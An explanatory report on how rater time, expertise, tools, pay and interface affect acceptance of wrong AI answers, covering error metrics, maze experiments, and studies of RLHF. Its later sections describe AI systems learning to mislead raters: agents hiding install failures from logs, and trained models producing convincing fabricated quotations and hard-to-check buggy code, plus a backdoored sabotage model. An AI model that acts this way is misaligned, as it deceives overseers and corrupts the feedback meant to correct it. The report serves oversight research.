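# How Time, Expertise, Tools, Pay and Interface Affect Whether Raters Accept Wrong AI Answers

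## What it means for a rater to be misled, and how it is measured

A rater is a person or AI model that judges whether an AI output, such as an answer to a question, a computer program or a comment on a student's code, is correct. Raters sometimes reject correct outputs and sometimes accept wrong ones. Only the second mistake counts as being misled, in the sense that researchers can measure. How often it happens depends partly on the output and partly on how much time raters have, what they know, what they may look up, how they are paid and what the screen shows.

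Developers use raters' verdicts to train models, rank them and decide what to release. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, note that companies use crowdsourced ratings to evaluate, train and advertise their models, and that these ratings often come from anonymous users who may spend about a minute on each. Such ratings are noisy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot replies, identical content received scores across the entire scale. A working condition that makes raters accept more wrong answers does more harm than noise alone, because it pushes many verdicts in the same direction. More wrong answers then pass evaluation, and training may reward the model for producing them.

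The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on curated prompts and responses. Raters then compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those comparisons so that it can give any response a numerical score. Finally, developers train the first model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Scores are usually linked to comparisons by the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ is $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1.

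This procedure doesn't check whether an answer is right, and the reward model is trained to reproduce raters' verdicts, including the mistaken ones. If the mistakes are independent and scatter evenly around a stable judgement, they average out over many labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that they may not average out when working conditions shift raters' judgements in a common direction, because the reward model then fits the average of the shifted judgements. Their paper concerns strain on raters and offers a hypothesis without data of its own, but the averaging argument would apply equally if a short time limit caused the shift.

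To judge whether a rater accepted a wrong answer, a researcher needs a verdict to treat as the truth, called the gold label. Wen and colleagues used a reading-comprehension dataset in which three to five people without time limits had settled the right choice for each question. They also used a programming dataset in which a program counts as correct only if it passes every unit test (a small check that runs the program on a given input). Each problem had 34 tests on average. A gold label is often just a verdict that people reached with more time or better checks, so it can also be wrong. If the tests miss a bug, a rater who spots it will be scored as wrong.

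### Two error rates, discrimination and bias

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that a rater accepts as correct. The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the rater rejects. Research on AI advice calls the two errors over-reliance and under-reliance, and other papers call the false acceptance rate the false positive rate. Because the false acceptance rate is calculated only over wrong outputs, a rater can have a high rate and still make few mistakes overall if few outputs are wrong.

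Take an invented case. Two raters each judge the same 100 answers, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 69 | 54 |
| Right answers rejected | 1 | 16 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 19 | 4 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 11 | 26 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False acceptance rate | 63% | 13% |
| False rejection rate | 1% | 23% |
| Share of all answers accepted | 88% | 58% |

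Both raters are right 80 times out of 100, yet A accepts almost five times as many wrong answers as B. If A and B were the same person under two working conditions, a study that reported only accuracy would find that the change had no effect.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and statistics, offers a way to say what differs between them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to human oversight of AI, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used it to analyse how people take AI advice. Write $H$ for the share of correct outputs that the rater accepts and $F$ for the false acceptance rate. Then

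$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. The quantity $d'$ measures discrimination, that is, how well the rater tells correct outputs from wrong ones. It is zero for a rater who accepts both equally often. The quantity $c$ measures acceptance bias, the rater's general readiness to say "correct" whatever the output. Negative values mean a lean towards accepting, positive values a lean towards rejecting.

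In the invented case, $d'$ is 1.85 for both raters, while $c$ is −1.27 for A and +0.18 for B. So A and B are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and differ only in how readily they accept an answer.

This matters for judging any remedy. A change in conditions can cut false acceptances by helping raters see which answers are wrong, or it can do so by making them warier of everything. Pure wariness turns an A into a B, which here swaps 15 false acceptances for 15 false rejections. That may be a good trade where a wrong answer is dangerous and a rejected one costs little, but nobody has become better at judging. (The formulas assume that both bell curves have the same spread, and small samples make the estimates rough. With 30 wrong answers, a single verdict moves the false acceptance rate by more than three points.)

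The same masking occurs in real data. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 AI models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs, and compared their verdicts with human experts' labels where these were available. Most of the AI judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepted exactly 96% of the valid feedback and rejected 25% of the invalid feedback would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less than the 92.5% it would score by accepting everything.

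The strictest judge in that set was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid. Those figures give a $d'$ of about 1.1, as does a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback. On these numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro was stricter than such a judge but no better at distinguishing valid feedback from invalid.

People sometimes lean towards rejecting AI advice instead. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, with over 41,000 human judgements on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and misleading headlines. When a person's own judgement clashed with the AI's, people adopted the AI's advice 34% of the time when it was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those pooled rates correspond to a $c$ of roughly +0.6, which means people were reluctant to take the advice, and a $d'$ of only about 0.4,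 which means they were poor at telling right advice from wrong.

The 20% leaves out every case in which the person and the AI independently made the same mistake, though, so it is not a false acceptance rate as defined above. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found them split on whether to count such cases. Ten studies counted any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, whatever the person had thought beforehand. Another ten looked only at cases where either the person's first answer or the advice was correct, but not both, and checked whether the person's final answer was correct. The narrower count better isolates the influence of the advice, but the broader one seems more useful for training and release decisions, because a wrong answer does the same damage whether the rater already shared the mistake or was led into it by the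 AI. In this report, "false acceptance" means the broader count.

Of the 22 studies in the same review, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance. A lower over-reliance rate could mean that raters were better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones, or that they were less willing to accept any AI answer. Readers cannot tell which without the under-reliance rate or the figures to calculate it.

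*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which a condition of judging produced this pattern. Benk and Miller randomly assigned 290 people to five versions of a word puzzle, in which they judged whether a set of words contained a given theme. Neither overall accuracy nor $d'$ differed significantly between versions. But $c$ was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three versions where an AI made a recommendation than in the version without AI, so people needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. The experiment measured errors about the puzzle rather than acceptance of wrong AI outputs, so it supports the point about measurement but provides little direct evidence about false acceptance.

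The false acceptance rate also depends on which wrong answers it includes. As a model improves, it tends to stop making obvious errors first, and the errors that remain may be harder to catch. Wen and colleagues therefore computed the rate only on questions that both models they compared got wrong.

### Approval and correctness

Approval is the share of all outputs that a rater accepts, and it is what a leaderboard or an internal evaluation often reports. It need not equal the share that is correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the relation for AI judges, and the same arithmetic holds for people. If $\theta$ is the true share of correct outputs, $F$ the false acceptance rate and $R$ the false rejection rate, expected approval is

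$$p = \theta\,(1 - R) + (1 - \theta)\,F.$$

Rater A approves 88% of the invented answers and rater B approves 58%, though 70% are right in both cases. A rater who accepts every answer reports that 100% are right, regardless of how many actually are.

Approval overstates correctness when $\theta$ is below $F/(F+R)$ and understates it above that point. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones, for which the crossing point is 75%. The crossing point for rater A is about 98%, so A's approval overstates the correctness of nearly any model. For rater B it is about 37%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the same relationship holds for win rates, where the judge picks the better of two outputs.

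If someone knows both error rates, the relation runs backwards:

$$\theta = \frac{p - F}{1 - F - R}.$$

Lee and colleagues estimate the two rates on a calibration set, a smaller batch of outputs with human labels, and then use them to correct the raw score. This works as long as the same rates hold for the outputs under test. A change in judging conditions can easily break that assumption. For example, if hurry changes raters' error rates, the rates measured on unhurried raters can't be used to correct the verdicts of hurried ones.

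The formula also means that approval can rise with no gain in correctness. When 30% of answers are wrong, each ten-point rise in the false acceptance rate adds three points to approval. When Wen and colleagues trained models with RLHF and showed the results to timed raters, approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 points while correctness barely changed.

### The five conditions

Time allowed is the limit that whoever runs the task sets for judging one output, while time spent is how long the rater takes and is part of the rater's response. The two can be close. Wen and colleagues gave raters ten minutes (600 seconds) per program, and the raters used 540 to 558 seconds on average. But time spent can also change when the limit does not. Benk and Miller varied only the design of the interaction, and average decision times ranged from 28.9 seconds when participants saw only a recommendation to 48.5 seconds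 when they explored the evidence without a recommendation. People also spend longer on hard items, so a correlation between time spent and errors is weak evidence about the effect of a longer limit. RLHF datasets seldom allow even that correlation to be calculated. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, timestamps are often available, but time on task, breaks and workload usually are not.

Expertise is the knowledge and skill in the subject that a rater already has. For an AI rater, the equivalent is the model's ability at that kind of problem. Researchers can recruit experts and novices but cannot easily assign expertise at random, so comparisons between the two groups may also reflect other differences.

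Access to sources and tools covers what the rater may consult besides the output itself, such as the passage a question is about, a web search, a place to run code or a critique by another AI model. A rater who must judge an answer about a story without being able to read the story has restricted access, no matter how much time they have.

Pay and penalties are the amount a rater can gain or lose and the rule that ties that amount to the verdict. The rule matters as much as the amount, because a bonus for every correct verdict rewards accuracy, whereas a rater can avoid a fine for false acceptances by rejecting everything.

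The interface is how the output and any help are presented, and how raters must respond. It includes highlighting, displayed confidence scores, the order of the steps, and whether raters give a yes-or-no verdict, use a rating scale or compare two outputs. The response format directly affects the measured error rates. Wen and colleagues had raters report their confidence on a five-level scale and counted only answers above 50% as acceptance, so an undecided rater counted as rejecting the output. A forced yes-or-no choice could have led some undecided raters to accept wrong outputs.

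Access and interface can be hard to tell apart. Access covers whether the rater can read an AI critique, while interface covers whether the critique appears before or after the rater's own first judgement. Researchers can also change two conditions at once without meaning to. For example, if they add an AI critique but keep a fixed time limit, reading the critique leaves the rater less time for the answer itself.

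### False acceptance and the intent to deceive

To measure false acceptance, researchers compare a rater's verdict on an output with the output's gold label. The model's intent does not affect the measurement. A weak model's accidental error, a fabricated quotation that training happened to favour and an error that a researcher planted all count the same if the rater accepts them.

Wen and colleagues distinguish intended from unintended misleading by what the developers intended. They call misleading intended when researchers cause it deliberately, for instance by prompting a model to deceive people or by training it to write subtly vulnerable code when a trigger appears. They call it unintended when it emerges from ordinary training. A false acceptance rate doesn't establish whether the model itself has anything like an intention.

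The source of the errors can still affect the false acceptance rate. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those a model makes unprompted, and errors that survived training against raters have already got past something much like a rater. A rate measured on errors from one source may therefore not hold for the others.

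## Models of when a rater checks an answer

Researchers have modelled two reasons why a rater might accept a wrong answer. Checking it may be too much trouble, or nothing the rater can see may reveal the mistake. More money or time might lead the rater to put in more effort, but neither would supply the missing information.

### Checking as a choice

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) suggests that AI explanations failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier experiments because they didn't reduce the effort of checking an answer. If a question is about a passage of text, for instance, reading the AI's written reasoning can take as much effort as reading the passage. Those experiments had repeatedly found that explanations left over-reliance unchanged or made it worse, although many researchers had expected them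 to help people notice bad reasoning and reject wrong answers. Some researchers blamed cognitive bias, such as a tendency to trust any answer that comes with an explanation.

In one model, people choose between relying on the AI and engaging with the task, either by solving it alone or by verifying the AI's answer. They weigh effort and time against money, stakes and satisfaction, mostly without being aware of it. Because people value these things differently, the model predicts how groups of raters will behave rather than what any one person will do.

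Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, write a choice of this kind as a formula. Theirs concerns whether to accept an AI's answer or solve the problem oneself. Adapted to checking, it says that a rater checks when

$$(q - a)\,S > \lambda.$$

Here $a$ is the chance that accepting an output without checking it is right, which is one minus the error base rate (the share of outputs that are wrong), and $q$ is the chance that the verdict is right after a check. The stakes, $S$, are what the rater gains from a right verdict plus what the rater loses from a wrong one, and $\lambda$ is what the rater gives up to check, in the same units. The left-hand side is the expected gain from a check.

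Suppose that 20% of answers are wrong, so $a = 0.8$, that a check raises the chance of a right verdict from 0.8 to 0.95, and that the rater values time at $12 an hour, or a third of a cent per second. If a right verdict pays 1 cent and a wrong one pays nothing, a check gains 0.15 cents on average, which is worth less than half a second of the rater's time. If a right verdict pays 50 cents, the gain is 7.5 cents, which is worth about 22 seconds. For a one-minute check to be worthwhile, a right verdict would have to pay about $1.33.

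The formula implies that never checking can be sensible for a rater, even though it means accepting every wrong answer. Holstein and colleagues stress that people may defer to an AI even when they know they would do better on their own, if the improvement isn't worth the effort. The stakes in the formula are the rater's, not the developer's, and a false acceptance that costs a rater 50 cents could do far more damage in a training set.

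The formula implies that improving a model can remove the rater's incentive to check. If only 5% of answers are wrong and a check still gives the right verdict 95% of the time, then $q - a$ is zero and no amount of pay makes checking worthwhile. Raters see fewer errors as the model improves, but they may accept a larger share of them.

Each of the five conditions enters the formula in its own place:

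- A time limit mainly restricts $q$. If a proper check takes 15 minutes and the limit is ten, the rater can only do a worse one. Once the check fits within the limit, extra minutes change nothing.
- Expertise raises $q$ and usually lowers $\lambda$, since an expert knows where to look.
- Sources and tools raise $q$, sometimes from little better than a guess, though a long source can be expensive to use.
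- Pay and penalties set $S$.
- The interface mostly changes $\lambda$, by making errors easier or harder to find. It can also change what the rater believes about $a$, for example by displaying a confidence score.

Raters act on their own estimates of these quantities, which may be wrong. Someone who thinks an AI is right 95% of the time will check less than someone who knows the figure is 80%. The formula also leaves out the option of rejecting an answer without checking it, so it is of little use for understanding false rejections.

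### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and an AI's suggestion of the right one, then gave their own answer. The researchers simulated the AI and made it right on 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people got right alone in pilot studies. They measured over-reliance by the false acceptance rate. Someone guessing at random would match a wrong suggestion 25% of the time.

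In the first study, 340 people were given either easy (10×10) and medium (25×25) mazes or only hard (50×50) ones. Half saw only the AI's suggestion, and the other half also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so people who saw it could check the suggestion by following the line instead of solving the maze.

The second study varied how much effort it took to use the explanation. It added 170 people who received the route as written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace onto the maze. In the fourth study, 114 people did hard mazes. Each correct answer earned a bonus of 1 cent on half the mazes and 50 cents on the other half. The mazes were grouped into blocks by bonus, and the order of the blocks was random.

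| Comparison, with the expected higher over-reliance first | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Medium v. easy mazes, suggestion only | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| Suggestion only v. highlighted route, easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Suggestion only v. highlighted route, medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Suggestion only v. highlighted route, hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written directions v. highlighted route, medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
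| Written directions v. highlighted route, hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 1-cent v. 50-cent bonus, hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

These estimates are probably differences in log-odds, because an interval elsewhere in the paper runs past 150, too large for a difference between percentages. If so, a participant with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong suggestion on a hard maze would have about a 15% chance with the highlighted route. Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents would lower the same participant's chance from 50% to about 28%. Highlighting the route, which makes the answer easier to check, therefore seems to have reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than a fiftyfold rise in the bonus did.

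Most of these results fit the account. People accepted more wrong suggestions when mazes were harder to solve. The highlighted route helped on hard mazes but made no clear difference on easy ones, which already took little effort to solve. Written directions did no better than the suggestion alone, which suggests that merely including an explanation wasn't enough to change behaviour in either direction.

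Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the highlighted route would also beat the suggestion alone on medium mazes, but it didn't clearly do so. They suggest that these mazes weren't hard enough. That may be right, but the account gives no way to tell in advance how hard a maze must be. They also expected the route's effect on hard mazes to depend on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, but found no clear sign that it did.

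The third study, which was exploratory, was designed to make errors as obvious as possible on hard mazes. In one version, the highlighted route stopped where it hit a wall. In the most salient version, it turned blue after crossing a wall, and over-reliance averaged 0%. Only 15 people saw that version, and judging by the design, each saw about three wrong suggestions, so the true rate could easily be several per cent. The blue line also marked the error, which left people little to check. The result shows that people reject answers they can see are wrong, but a real system could add such a marker only if it had already detected the error.

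In the fifth study (76 people), participants could give up part of their pay to get an explanation with the AI's suggestion. The researchers adjusted the offer after each choice to find how much participants valued an explanation. Out of 100 credits, participants gave up about 17 more for a highlighted route on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. They therefore valued explanations more when the explanations saved more work, as they should if the account is right, though 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents.

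Two limitations weaken these results. The second and third studies reused participants from earlier ones as comparison groups, so assignment to the different kinds of explanation was not fully random. The paper also doesn't report how often participants rejected correct suggestions, so it is unclear whether the bonus made them better at judging suggestions or just warier. Rejecting suggestions out of wariness alone would have been a poor strategy, though, because participants who rejected one still had to name the right exit to earn the bonus.

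More seriously, the results may not extend to text. Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues had registered two similar experiments in which people answered questions about one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia. They stopped both early because the effects didn't look large. They think five paragraphs were barely more work than one, since many participants reported skimming or searching for key words. This explanation would make the experiments consistent with the account, but they arrived at it after seeing the results. Answering questions about text is also closer than solving mazes to what most raters of AI outputs do.

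Explanations like the highlighted route may also be rare outside mazes. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Vasconcelos says that developers have few techniques that make verifying an answer much easier than doing the task by hand. Later experiments have varied both bonuses and explanations on other tasks.

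### What effort cannot fix

In a maze task, the rater can see all the evidence on the screen. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what an AI did. For example, an AI agent may run commands or read web pages in the background, while the rater sees a log or a final message.

In their model, the agent produces a sequence of events with a true value $G$. The rater sees only observations of these events, forms a belief about what probably happened, and calculates the expected value under that belief, $G_{\text{obs}}$. The rater then compares two sequences using a Bradley–Terry formula with $G_{\text{obs}}$ in place of $G$. Ordinary RLHF ignores this substitution, so with enough comparisons it trains the agent to maximise $G_{\text{obs}}$, which is how good its work looks to the rater.

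The rater can be wrong in either direction. Lang and colleagues define

$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}}),$$

so that $E^+$ is the amount by which the rater overestimates the agent's work and $E^-$ the amount by which the rater underestimates it. They then compare the trained agent's behaviour with the behaviour that would be best in truth.

- **Deceptive inflation** means that the average overestimate goes up and the behaviour looks better to the rater.
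- **Overjustification** means that the average underestimate goes down but the true value goes down too. The agent gives up something worthwhile in order to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who spends a whole hour with an adviser going over last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

The definitions of deceptive inflation and overjustification don't require the agent to intend anything. Lang and colleagues prove that when the same events always produce the same observations, any behaviour that scores higher under RLHF than the truly best behaviour must show at least one of the two.

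Their simplest example is an agent that installs software while the rater reads the log. The agent first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. The total becomes 11 if this succeeds and −4 if it fails. The agent can also try the installation with error messages switched off, but a hidden failure lowers the total by a further $h$ points because the rater dislikes having failures hidden.

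A log that mentions only the driver could mean that the agent stopped there or that it hid a failure. If the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at $b$, such a log looks worth

$$(1-b)\cdot 1 + b\,(-4-h) = 1 - b\,(5+h).$$

An openly reported failure looks worth −4 to the rater, so hiding it looks better whenever $b$, the rater's probability that a silent log conceals a failure, is below $5/(5+h)$. With $h = 1$ the threshold is 83%, so a rater who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure still rewards the agent for concealing it.

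Suppose the installation works half the time, with $h = 1$ and $b = 0.5$. The honest attempt is worth 3.5 points on average and looks worth the same. The attempt with hidden errors is worth 3 but looks worth 4.5, so RLHF selects it. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimate of 1.5 points.

More suspicion doesn't reliably help. Suppose instead that the installation works only 10% of the time and that the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The agent should stop after the driver, which is worth 1 point, but the rater would see a silent log and value it at −4.4. The rater correctly values an openly logged attempt at −2.5, so RLHF trains the agent to make a pointless attempt to show that it is hiding nothing, which is called overjustification. If the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, RLHF won't train the agent to stop at any level of suspicion.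 An attempt with hidden errors leaves either the same silent log as stopping or a visible success, so it always looks better than stopping.

Lang and colleagues confirmed the switch at the threshold in small simulations with an artificial rater. They have no data from people, and their rater is in some ways better than a real one, because it reads everything available and draws consistent conclusions. The model is useful here because training still goes wrong even though the rater is neither lazy nor rushed.

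A developer can sometimes correct for what raters cannot see. When the training procedure in the simulations used the rater's exact beliefs, it found the best behaviour in three of four test cases, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the remaining case, the feedback didn't contain enough information to identify the best behaviour. A successful installation produces the same log whether error messages were on or off, so the rater's choices show only the average value of the two cases. Many scoring rules fit those choices equally well, and some reward switching the messages off.

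### What the two models predict

In the checking formula, a rater who lacks the relevant information has a $q$ no higher than $a$, so the gain from checking is zero at any level of pay. The table shows how false acceptances should change when one condition changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Rater who could check but finds it costly | Rater who lacks the information |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time limit | Fewer, if the old limit was too short for a proper check | No change |
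| More expertise | Fewer, because checks are quicker and more reliable | Little change, apart from better guesses about what is hidden |
| Access to sources and tools | Fewer, if they are cheap to use | Fewer, perhaps by a lot |
| Higher pay for correct verdicts | Fewer, until the rater checks everything | No change |
| Interface that exposes errors | Fewer | No change, unless it reveals something previously hidden |

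The "no change" entries describe an extreme case. An answer often contains clues to its own mistakes, such as a contradiction, and a rater with more time or better pay may find them even without the source. A rater who has the source may still lack the time to use it. For example, a rater with one minute may not find the relevant information in a log of thousands of lines, even though it is there, and more time should help.

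The effect of each condition should also depend on the others. Giving raters a long source should do little if they have neither the time nor a reason to read it, and paying them more should do little if they have no source to read. An experiment that varies only one condition may find no effect because another condition is limiting how much raters check.

More checking should raise discrimination ($d'$), while more suspicion without the means to check should change only the acceptance bias ($c$). Under both models, if a penalty for false acceptances leads raters who cannot check to accept fewer wrong answers, they should also reject more correct ones.

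The models differ most in whether the AI learns from the rater's verdicts. Vasconcelos and colleagues take the AI's errors as given and model whether a rater catches them. In the model of Lang and colleagues, the AI is trained on the rater's verdicts, so it shifts towards errors the rater cannot see. It should also shift towards errors that are visible but take too much effort to find. A condition that helps raters catch errors in a fixed set of wrong answers might therefore help less with the answers of a model trained under that condition.

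## Training language models against timed raters

Wen and colleagues trained language models with RLHF and had people judge the models' answers under a time limit. They compared answers from before and after the training while keeping the raters' conditions the same. The experiment therefore bears on the previous section's last prediction, that a model trained on fallible judgments will shift towards errors its raters don't catch. It can't show how the raters would have done with more time or better tools.

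### The training signals

Wen and colleagues used stand-ins for human judgement during training instead of the timed raters. RLHF requires a score for every answer the model generates in training, and human verdicts are too expensive to collect at that rate.

In the reading task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between the right answer and the most popular wrong one, and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, and trained it separately against two reward models. One was trained on human verdicts on similar arguments from an earlier debate experiment, whose judges had no time limit. The other was trained on the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare replies from two chatbots.

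For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters usually tested each program themselves, with an average of 2.4 simple tests that avoided complicated inputs such as large numbers. The training therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset, defined as those the starting model's programs passed most often.

This stand-in's verdicts, based on two easy tests, had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another. The full test suite, which supplies the gold label, had a lower correlation with the raters' verdicts, 0.49.

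### The raters' conditions

| | Reading questions | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 35 native English speakers from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers; mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students | 10 students, mainly of computer science and electronic engineering, all experienced in Python |
| Time limit | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Access | The passage, shown with the model's argument | The problem, the program and a way to run it on inputs of their own |
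| Pay per verdict | $3 if right, $1.50 if wrong | $1 to $9, depending on the verdict and the stated confidence |
| Confidence scale | 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | The same |

Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers and 20 programmers and screened them with ten practice items each. They dropped readers with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. They also dropped programmers who submitted text that looked like ChatGPT's or who wrote careless tests. Unscreened raters would probably have accepted more wrong answers. The programming interface also blocked copying so that raters couldn't paste the code into a chatbot to check it.

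The sample gave raters a good reason to check. Out of 250 questions in each comparison, Wen and colleagues chose 200 on which the two models were both right or both wrong, in equal numbers, and 50 on which only one was right. Half of all the answers were therefore wrong, and a rater who accepted everything would have been right only half the time. (The researchers later reweighted the verdicts to match the models' usual mix of right and wrong answers.)

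Programmers earned $9 for a right verdict given with 100% confidence and $4 for one given with 75%. A wrong verdict earned $1 at 100% confidence and $2 at 75%, and "unsure" always earned $2. Wen and colleagues point out that this is not a proper scoring rule, so programmers did not always earn the most, on average, by stating their true confidence.

The arithmetic shows how far from proper it is. Suppose a programmer believes that a verdict has probability $p$ of being right. The expected payments, in dollars, are

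$$\text{100\% confident: } 9p + (1-p) = 1 + 8p, \qquad \text{75\% confident: } 4p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 2p.$$

Claiming certainty pays better whenever $p$ is above one in six. Even a rater who is guessing can expect 5 dollars for claiming certainty, compared with 3 dollars for claiming 75% confidence and 2 dollars for answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues designed the payments this way to discourage raters from choosing the middle option, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a probability. The scheme may also have raised the measured false acceptance rate for both models, because "unsure" counted as a rejection and raters had a financial reason to avoid it.

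### More wrong answers got through

| Task and training signal | False acceptance rate, before and after RLHF | Share of all verdicts that were mistaken, before and after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human verdicts on arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

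The false acceptance rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so the "before" and "after" figures in each row refer to the same questions. Each comparison had about 100 such questions. If the verdicts were independent, each rate would have a margin of error of up to ten points either way, so increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

The error rate rose for 71% of readers in the first comparison, 76% in the second, and 90% of programmers, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people. The programming result is the least certain because it comes from only ten people and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

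Someone guessing between the two reading answers would accept a wrong one half the time. The readers did slightly better than that before RLHF and much worse afterwards, so the arguments were leading them to the wrong answer.

The published figures also show whether raters became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or simply more willing to accept anything. In the notation of the earlier approval formula, the share of all verdicts that are mistaken is $e = \theta R + (1-\theta)F$. Subtracting approval, $p$, leaves $e - p = \theta(2R - 1)$. Correctness, $\theta$, barely changed, so the change in the false rejection rate, $R$, is

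$$\Delta R \approx \frac{\Delta e - \Delta p}{2\theta}.$$

If about half the reading answers were correct, the false rejection rate rose by around ten points in the first comparison and fell by around two in the second. For programs it hardly changed, whatever the value of $\theta$. If the raters had only become more lenient, they would have rejected clearly fewer correct answers. Instead, they accepted many more wrong answers while their false rejection rate fell little or not at all, so the harm came mostly from a reduced ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

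Raters put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. Readers used the full three minutes in both cases. Programmers spent an average of 18 seconds longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, with more varied inputs.

### How the errors escaped the raters' checks

RLHF made wrong answers harder to catch with the quick checks available to the raters. The starting model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. Some began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other, and some quoted irrelevant or nonsensical evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. The trained model also quoted genuine fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. Finding such a quotation in the text would make the argument look stronger to a reader.

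The programs changed in a similar way. Raters often began by looking for code likely to crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote less of it. Its wrong programs also had fewer functions and more tangled logic, so raters found them harder to follow and had to rely on tests.

In one example, the starting model's program passed 58.1% of the full test suite, but a rater could see from its clear structure that it missed a case. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%. The rater couldn't follow it and was misled when it passed all three tests they wrote.

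More tests of the same kind might not have helped much. Another faulty program passed four tests written by a rater but only 26.8% of the full suite. If the four tests had been drawn at random from that suite, the program would have passed them all about once in 200 tries ($0.268^4 \approx 0.005$). The rater's tests were much easier than the suite's. Ten extra minutes would therefore help a rater who used them to think of harder inputs rather than to write more easy ones.

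This fits the prediction that training moves errors to places where raters don't look. The study's design also partly caused it, because Wen and colleagues based the programming reward on how these raters tested programs. Raters with other habits might have caught more of the errors.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect errors automatically with a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The classifier had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage programs when a trigger appeared, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. Results for planted errors therefore may not carry over to errors that emerge in training.

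### Three minutes for a 16-minute read

The readers officially had access to the source, but they couldn't have read most of it. The paper that introduced the reading dataset, *QuALITY* (2021), gives an average passage length of 5,159 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. At 0.75 words per token, a common rule of thumb for English, that is about 3,900 words. If an adult reads 240 words a minute, which is also an assumption, the average passage takes

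$$\frac{5159 \times 0.75}{240} \approx 16 \text{ minutes}.$$

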